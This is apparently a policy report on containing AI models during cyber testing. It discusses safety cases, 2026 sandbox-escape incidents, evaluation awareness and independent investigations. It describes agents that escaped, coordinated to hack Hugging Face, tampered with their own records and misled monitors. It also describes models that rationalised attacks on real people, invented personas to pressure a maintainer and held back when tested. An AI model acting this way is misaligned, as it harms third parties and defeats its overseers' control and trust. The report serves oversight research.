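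Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss matters. If 1 per cent of attacks use a trick that defeats all three safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest, together they miss about 1.1 per cent of attacks. That is more than ten times the figure for full independence, even though each safeguard still misses 10 per cent overall. The shared weakness accounts for nearly all the failures, so the developer would gain much more by fixing it than by adding a fourth safeguard that the same trick also defeats.

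Safeguards for AI models are often not independent of each other. A company may train two classifiers on the same examples, or use a model to monitor another version of itself. Two barriers may depend on the same computer or the same administrator's password. For this reason, RAND's scheme requires two, four and eight *independent* layers, which excludes layers that share a password.

A developer can measure how much its safeguards' failures overlap by trying the same attacks on each safeguard separately and counting the attacks that all of them miss. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of 10,000 test attacks, and their failures are independent, all three should miss about 10 of the same attacks. If they share 300 misses, the failures are not independent, and multiplying the miss rates would understate how often all three fail. Because this test is fairly cheap, any developer who cites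 several layers of protection should publish the combined miss rate, or give it to an assessor if publishing it would help attackers.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Showing that a model is contained requires both test results and an explanation of why, taken together, they support that conclusion. A *safety case* provides this through a chain of claims, arguments and evidence. The claim is a statement of what is safe and in what circumstances. The evidence is a set of facts that an assessor can check, and the argument is the reasoning for why those facts make the claim true.

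*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) covers models with some ability to hack. It uses an *inability argument*, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. This is the simplest kind of safety case, because if it succeeds the developer doesn't need to prove much about the safeguards. But it no longer works for models such as Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, whose developers accept that the models have dangerous hacking abilities, so the safety cases for these models have to depend on containment.

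Consider a hypothetical company that wants to test the hacking skill of a new model on a simulated network for two weeks, with its misuse safeguards off. Its overall claim is that the test will not harm anyone outside the network. A short case might look like this:

1. **The model can't get out.** The sandbox connects only to the servers that run the model. Staff check this before each run, and outside specialists spent a month trying to break out and failed.
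2. **If it did get out, staff would stop it within 15 minutes.** The monitor caught 95 out of 100 staged escapes, and staff shut everything down within 15 minutes in all of 20 unannounced drills.
3. **It could do little harm in 15 minutes.** The model has no passwords for real systems, and the servers it might reach have no direct route to the internet.
4. **It is unlikely to try.** In 3,000 earlier runs on varied tasks, some of them impossible, it never tried to leave.

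The argument is that serious harm would require all four claims to be false, so no single claim has to be certain. An assessor would check each claim and then whether they could fail together. For instance, if the monitor depends on the same servers that the model would reach by breaking out, a breakout might also cause the monitor to fail. The assessor would also note that 20 successful drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

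The weakest step is the company's inference, in the first claim, that the model can't get out because the specialists couldn't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish a lower bound on ability. The specialists' failure therefore shows only that they did not find a way out in the time they had, and the new model may be better at finding flaws than they are.

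Zero Energy is a worrying precedent because, on every run, GPT-6.2 Astra found a way into the network that its expert builders had missed. If the builders of a sandbox are no better at spotting their own mistakes, a specialist's failure to break out of it in a month is weak evidence that it would contain such a model.

The other claims can't fully make up for this. The third looks doubtful for a model that can do hours of expert work in minutes, and the fourth relies on the model's conduct, which is a poor substitute for a barrier. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes more generally that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

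More testing by the same specialists would help a little, but the company would do better to change the design so that the case relies less on their failure to break out. It could also put the servers that run the model inside the isolated network, much as Thiergart and colleagues propose for AI research. A model that broke out of the sandbox would then still be in a closed network. The company could also automate the shutdown so that it takes seconds and doesn't depend on someone reading an alert. Both changes cost money and make the test less convenient, but they replace a guess about the model's skill with facts an engineer can check.

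The company should also state when its case expires. This one covers one model, with one set of tools, for two weeks. If the company gave the model internet access, extended the test to two months or replaced the model with a more capable one, the specialists' results and the 3,000 clean runs would no longer apply to what the company was doing, and it would need to make the case again.

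## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI were testing acted against real companies and people. The largest and best-documented incident was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards for the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all could install software from a shared internal service.

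That service was the weak point. OpenAI later found that agents in training runs had been leaving messages for one another on it since May, and that some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

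The third warning was the hardest to overlook. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked the service out, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, but the leaders of the response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

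OpenAI also had nobody watching the agents' reasoning. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) cites an employee who said that the company carefully monitors agents on its programming platform but does not, by default, monitor the separate system where it evaluates models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the monitors the company already used on many training runs and most internal programming did not cover these tests, where it had removed the most protection.

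### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Over the next two days, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. They also used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with help from its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous system running on an unknown model. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

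OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because agents were also breaking into its research systems. An alert on 19 July led staff to this activity, and they connected it to the Hugging Face attack a day later. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the first break-in and eight weeks after its staff first noticed something wrong.

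In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 95 per cent of the agents were running on the unreleased model.

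Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the message board. Some of those that found it refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". This did little to protect Hugging Face, because agents shared what they found, and an agent that could not have got out alone could use a route that another had opened. One agent, for example, found 14 working sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

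This weakens any safety case that treats each test run as independent. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way out and shares it with the others, the developer may have hundreds of escapes to deal with instead of one.

### The other cases

The Mythos Preview escape, which Anthropic disclosed in April, was the first case to become public. Booth reports that Anthropic learned of the escape when the model emailed the researcher in charge, who was having lunch in a park. The model had been asked to send that email as part of the experiment, so it is not evidence that Anthropic would have noticed an escape without one.

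After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six runs. All six involved tests by Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

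In the most damaging of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database containing several hundred rows, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security firm. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

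In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which staff came across while preparing material for METR. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that the model gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

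These incidents were hard to find because they were so rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

Meta's case was similar. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner gave one of Meta's models internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the partner as Irregular, and reports that the model changed the hacked company's internal systems. Irregular also reported an incident with OpenAI's models. Three competing developers had relied on the same contractor to keep their models offline,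 and its mistakes affected all three.

AISI deliberately turned on internet access for a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

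The comparison below covers the four sets of cases but excludes the Mythos email, because in that test the model was following an instruction to escape.

| Tests by or for | Safeguards | Internet access | Who noticed | Time to detection | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Reduced | Blocked, but agents got through | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Eight days from the first break-in to OpenAI's alert | Code, credentials and limited internal data taken |
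| Anthropic (four cases) | Off in at least three | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in later searches | Up to about seven months | Four organisations broken into |
| Meta | Reduced | Open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear | One company's internal systems changed |
| AISI | Misuse filters off | Open on purpose | AISI's security monitoring | Up to three days | None found |

All of these cases involved reduced safeguards, so none is good evidence of how often the public versions of the models would do the same. OpenAI later found that its product's standard instructions and tools could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both are the companies' own judgements after the event, but the products are plausibly much safer than the models in these tests.

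Victims did not reliably detect the intrusions either. Hugging Face noticed its intruders quickly, but it is a technology company with AI-assisted security. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. A small business or a hospital might never learn of an intrusion unless the developer told it.

### Why the agents did it

The OpenAI agents were only trying to get a passing score, and many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. Twenty-two per cent of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

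Most of the agents had already produced the required answer without doing the task, but they believed that the scoring program would check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

The same mistaken belief led agents to look for ways to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents succeeded in disguising some of their actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. That is reassuring about this incident, but developers who rely on transcripts as evidence of good conduct need a copy that the model can't alter.

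OpenAI's training had probably encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of the research model's training runs progressed.

Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Another AI model made up the results of every action, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen in reality. But it is good evidence that rewarding a model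 for cheating can lead it to do much worse things for a high score.

Developers will struggle to avoid this entirely. When Anthropic checked its training tasks in the spring, it flagged more than 10 per cent for problems such as broken instructions or opportunities to cheat. Its reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

In July, Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By the end of August, it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The first was *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the models may have explained away signs that their targets were real. The second was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the company is most concerned about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned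 that publishing the malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

The later account is more convincing. Someone told that a building is an empty film set has an excuse for breaking a window, but less of one after noticing people inside. Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as real in all four of its runs and continued each time.

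### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Many security professionals think the incidents are evidence of carelessness by companies more than of AI that can't be controlled. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several of them. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne takes the hacks seriously but objects to people using them as an excuse to predict doom. Matt Hartman, formerly of CISA, wants companies to monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, and accepts that this will mean some loss of speed and capability.

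Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, makes the most specific criticism. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed because agents could connect to a service for installing software. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which often have an *air gap*, meaning no physical connection to the internet.

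This view fits most of the cases well. At Irregular, someone only had to check beforehand whether the test machines could reach the internet. AISI could have kept the connection off. Anthropic's models mostly got into their targets with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI's agents used zero-days, which a company can't patch in advance. Khlaaf's argument still applies, since an air gap doesn't depend on knowing the flaws. Without any new science, OpenAI could have put the software its agents needed, and the servers that ran them, inside a network with no outside connection. It could also have stopped the test on 27 June.

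Other researchers expect ordinary measures to fail against stronger models. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, asks what to expect from much more powerful models if companies can't contain one this capable. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit advocacy group, supports stronger containment but wants to prepare for a world where "even best practices aren't really good enough". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

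The cases can't confirm this prediction, because the testers in each one had left out a basic precaution. They are therefore not evidence that containment fails when testers follow best practice.

But some details support Hobbhahn and Wildeford. OpenAI's staff repaired the shared service after 5 July much as a competent security team would after an ordinary break-in, and the agents got past the repairs in about a day. The agents later reached credentials for the company's monitoring tool, which might let an intruder disable its alerts. The day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another internal model had escaped its sandbox. The employee who spoke to Booth said it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

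These incidents are therefore strong evidence against the kind of ordinary security in which a company keeps a useful connection open and fixes its flaws as they are found, but almost no evidence against removing the connection. Ordinary security in Khlaaf's stricter sense would probably have prevented every one of them.

Ordinary precautions such as air gaps have two serious limits. First, a nuclear reactor can run without the internet, but customers buy AI agents largely to work online, so an air gap can protect a test but not most products. Second, people have to apply the precautions correctly every time, over hundreds of thousands of runs and across several contractors. Well-funded companies with skilled security staff failed to do so for months, which is worrying even though the precautions are ordinary.

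Two of the other arguments in Johnson's article are narrower than they may seem. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run freely, because the models need computers that essentially exist only in data centres. This is a strong argument against the fear that a model could hide on home computers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to copy themselves, because they carried out the whole attack while running on OpenAI's machines. A developer can stop such agents by shutting down their servers, but only after it notices them.

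Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would work, survive or escape the police. Martin is right that the July attack is very weak evidence for such a sweeping prediction. But a company that runs hospitals or power stations has reason to worry about much smaller attacks.

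### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and moved its weights to restricted storage. It now runs high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation and uses its own models to look for weaknesses in that isolation. It requires that a model's reasoning be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or tests. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

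OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after studying the attack. Detecting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before would be stronger evidence that the monitoring works. Staff also received an alert two weeks before the attack and let the test continue, so the new rule that they must pause the work unless they can quickly establish that an alert is a false alarm may matter more than the monitoring.

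Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests of unreleased models and found several sandbox configuration errors that models had used, but none that had led to harm outside the sandboxes.

Outside testers who work with Anthropic's unreleased models under reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to similar precautions. They should keep the internet off by default, check that it is off before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. They should also confirm that every task has a solution. Anthropic tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model can obey the first even if someone has left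 the connection on. If the model discovers that the second is false, it has a reason to doubt everything else it was told.

Irregular paused the evaluations involved in OpenAI's incident and added safeguards to its test environment, according to OpenAI. Two days after Meta's disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about Meta's sandboxes, its ability to detect problems as they happen and its process for approving reduced safeguards.

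These changes address the right problems, and most are the ordinary precautions the security professionals had in mind. The companies have also changed how they train their models, which goes further than those professionals suggested.

Outsiders have examined the attack on Hugging Face more closely than the repairs. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their work did not cover its planned remedies. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was advising the company. At the end of August, Anthropic had already resumed its cyber tests but was still planning its independent review with METR.

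The Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and may obtain documents that no invited reviewer would see. But the investigation is likely to focus on whether OpenAI broke the law in July, not on whether its new sandboxes work. OpenAI could test the sandboxes by letting outside specialists attack them using a model as capable as the one that escaped, and publish how long the specialists tried and how far they got.

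## How far can the tests and the testers be trusted?

Letting specialists attack OpenAI's sandboxes would be informative only if the test were realistic and the specialists could report what they found. A reassuring result can be wrong because the model behaves differently outside the test, or because the company kept the testers from looking where the problem was.

### Tests that draw out too little

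*Under-elicitation* occurs when a test fails to draw out a model's full ability, much as giving a student ten minutes for a three-hour exam would fail to show what she knows. The usual causes are too few tokens, poor tools, and safeguards that block the answer.

Under-elicitation can hide bad conduct as well as skill. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tested eight models on simulated hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it filled its million-token working memory and had to stop early in 153 of its 200 runs. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8 per cent of runs, and the researchers think the rate could have been higher in longer tests.

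Testers can fix much of this by paying for longer runs and better tools. That won't help if a model holds back on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hold back, the company's monitors mostly missed it.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening".

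Such suspicions can distort a result in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, so the test exaggerates the danger. The test can also hide the danger, because a model may behave unusually well when it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

The July incident gave AISI a practical reason to study this. Claude Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a real software project while describing that person as simulated. If the model had made an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

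### AISI's replay of the July incident

UK AISI announced the results of its replay on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The replay relied on the summaries that agents write, and then continue from, when the record of their work gets too long. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted malicious code to the maintainer, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.

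They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the response to every command, so nothing reached the internet. They ran the test 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model. They also asked the models directly about the same situation.

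With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked when it resumed the task. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. If the model's true rate of continuing were below 89 per cent, the chance of seeing it continue in all 25 runs would be less than one in 20.

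Adding a prohibition worked much better than giving the facts alone. When the researchers also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This supports Anthropic's new practice of telling models what they must not do, instead of only describing their situation. Three failures in 25 is still alarming for such a plain order, although the model might be more likely to obey an order from a user than one in its own notes.

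The replay is also strong evidence against relying on interviews. Asking a model whether it would harm someone is easy, but with enough clarifications Mythos 5 would have passed. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap between a model's answers and its actions depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

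Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for its belief that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument across the models, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

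This also makes monitoring harder. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Why newer models did better

The larger experiment, with 100 simulated scenarios, produced very different rates for different models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tools' results were fake | Main reason given for stopping |
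|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
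| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better than it did, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the task was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to respect limits, or the models may simply have become better at recognising tests.

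The same score can fit both explanations. Imagine a model that attacks 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 98 per cent of tests, it will attack in about 1 per cent of them:

0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent.

A hypothetical model that attacks 60 per cent of the time, but holds back when it recognises a test, could get nearly the same score as a model that attacks 1 per cent of the time whether or not it is being tested. In real work, with no test to recognise, the first model would attack 60 times as often as the second.

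The reasons in the table are some evidence that the newer models really are better, since they mostly stopped because the attack was wrong rather than difficult. But a model that had recognised the test would probably give the same reasons. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the change. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the change to better alignment, which seems right on this evidence.

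GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met practical obstacles, so its clean record is less reassuring than it looks. It might have gone further with an easier target or more skill.

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case to interpret. In OpenAI's temptation tests, Astra stayed within bounds and GPT-5.6 Sol often did not, but in AISI's scenarios Astra went out of bounds more often than Sol. Astra may have attacked in those scenarios because it believed nothing in them was real, as it stated in 89 per cent of runs. But the attacks were still against its instructions, and the Mythos 5 case has already shown that a model can be wrong about what is real. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that its models suspect a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, or about one real task in 130.

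Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness, or signs that the model recognised it was being tested, in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The November system card, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, says the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

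Those two changes are worse together because researchers mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI had already found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. The measured rates of evaluation awareness are therefore best treated as minimums. A better check would compare a model's test results with its behavior in ordinary monitored work, but the developers hold most of the records of that work.

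### The cost of testing without safeguards

Testers switch safeguards off because they can't learn how far a model would get if a classifier stops its attack halfway. Safeguards can also hinder the investigation of an attack. When Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood studied the Hugging Face break-in, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the records. Its cyber classifiers initially caused problems, and the researchers call OpenAI's decision to switch them off "crucial for our work".

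The same conditions make a test more dangerous. The agents in AISI's July test had internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI hadn't told them not to use it. The Record quotes AISI admitting that its "evaluation design choices" partly enabled the incident. Following up on an incident also takes time away from testing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

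AISI's replay avoided this danger by simulating everything, but models can notice a simulation, which is why AISI left Astra out of its main replay results. No single test therefore provides all three of full ability, realism and safety.

A sensible programme would measure a model's hacking skill with the safeguards off, on real machines with no outside connection, and then test the finished product with its safeguards on. Testers could use simulations to study how the model responds to temptation, as long as they treated good behaviour there as weak evidence. They should very rarely turn off the safeguards and allow internet access at the same time, because doing so risks harming people who never agreed to take part.

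### Six days at OpenAI

Even a well-designed test has limited use if the company decides what outsiders may examine. The best case to study is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's safeguards and repairs worked.

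The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. They could read what it had written, but they couldn't change one fact and see whether the model still attacked, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

The three investigators also had far too much to read. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one search for tampered transcripts, the agents missed several cases.

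OpenAI had reasons for some of these limits. It said it chose the dates to cover the period from when a model first gained administrator access to the shared service to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. It had also cut off its own researchers' access to the main model, a reasonable precaution given that the model had just attacked another company. No law required OpenAI to invite outsiders, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment informed its own analysis.

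The investigators praised OpenAI's openness. The company had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, let them question nine researchers in some depth, and gave them a tenfold increase in the limit on how fast they could use Sol. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got a much fuller set only on the last visit, and Greenblatt wrote that this "shifted greatly" their understanding of what had happened. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, but the need for them is the best evidence that the original plan was inadequate.

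The report's independence was limited too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it capped direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning at 30. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. The investigators wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes.

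The limits on the investigation seem to have kept questions out of it more than they softened its answers. The investigators still published a deeply embarrassing account of 700 agents attacking another company together, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) found it far more revealing than OpenAI's own report. A reader on the forum LessWrong therefore went too far in arguing, in a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, that a report with these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Readers can trust much of what the report contains, but they shouldn't take its lack of information about May or OpenAI's repairs as good news.

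Cotra drew a broader conclusion, which Jackson and Ford quote approvingly: the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators voluntarily.

### Access that a company can withhold

AISI's access to models can lapse easily, as it did in September when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. American organisations did get the model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions fears among UK officials that American companies were becoming protectionist, and notes that Anthropic had not explained its decision.

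This happened less than a month after AISI published its account of Mythos 5's misconduct. There is no evidence that the two were connected, and the companies' dealings with the US government may well explain it. Anthropic also worked closely with AISI on the October replay, which included Mythos 5.1. But by then the model had been available to customers for weeks, so AISI's findings came too late to affect the release.

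### Secret and published results

A tester also needs to be free to tell people what it found. AISI published the conditions of its April test of Mythos Preview along with the scores, so readers could judge the result. Senator Warner's account of the test on classified systems gave no such details, and people argued for weeks about what it meant.

Some secrecy is necessary to protect classified networks and to keep test questions out of models' training data, where they would inflate later scores. Neither reason justifies hiding the method or the overall result. The American government could publish how many attempts a model had, whether its safeguards were on and whether it appeared to recognise the test, without revealing any flaws.

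AISI's replay is a good model for the rest. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, a larger group saw redacted versions, and the public got the rates, the methods and many short excerpts. But AISI was investigating its own incident, so METR's separate review is still needed.

Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings by outsiders. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the card includes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic deserves credit for including it, but testers should be free to publish such results whether or not the company does.

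### What a credible assessment would need

Outside assessors would need to run the model itself, with and without its safeguards, and to read its full reasoning. After an incident, the developer should keep a sealed copy that assessors can question on an isolated system, because no one can replay the incident if the model is deleted or locked away from everyone. The assessors should also choose which records to examine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of that data to see whether the model's behaviour changes. AISI suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for convenient conclusions, but AISI lacked the information to test this.

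Six days is too short for an incident of this size. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own incidents is a much better starting point. It allows eight weeks, which the two can extend, gives access to material from outside the incident period, and permits staff to share confidential information. Eight weeks would be awkward before a release, however, because OpenAI began selling Astra only four weeks after first warning about it. Assessors would have to start while the developer was still using the model internally. They would also need AI tools to read the records, preferably from a company whose models they weren't investigating.

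The company should be able to ask for passwords, unpatched flaws and trade secrets to be removed from an assessor's report, but someone else should settle disputes about what qualifies. Assessors also need funding that doesn't depend on the company's approval, and access that the company can't withdraw after a bad report. AISI has public funding, but it still has to ask the company for access to its next model.

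## Can limiting access to trusted users control the risk?

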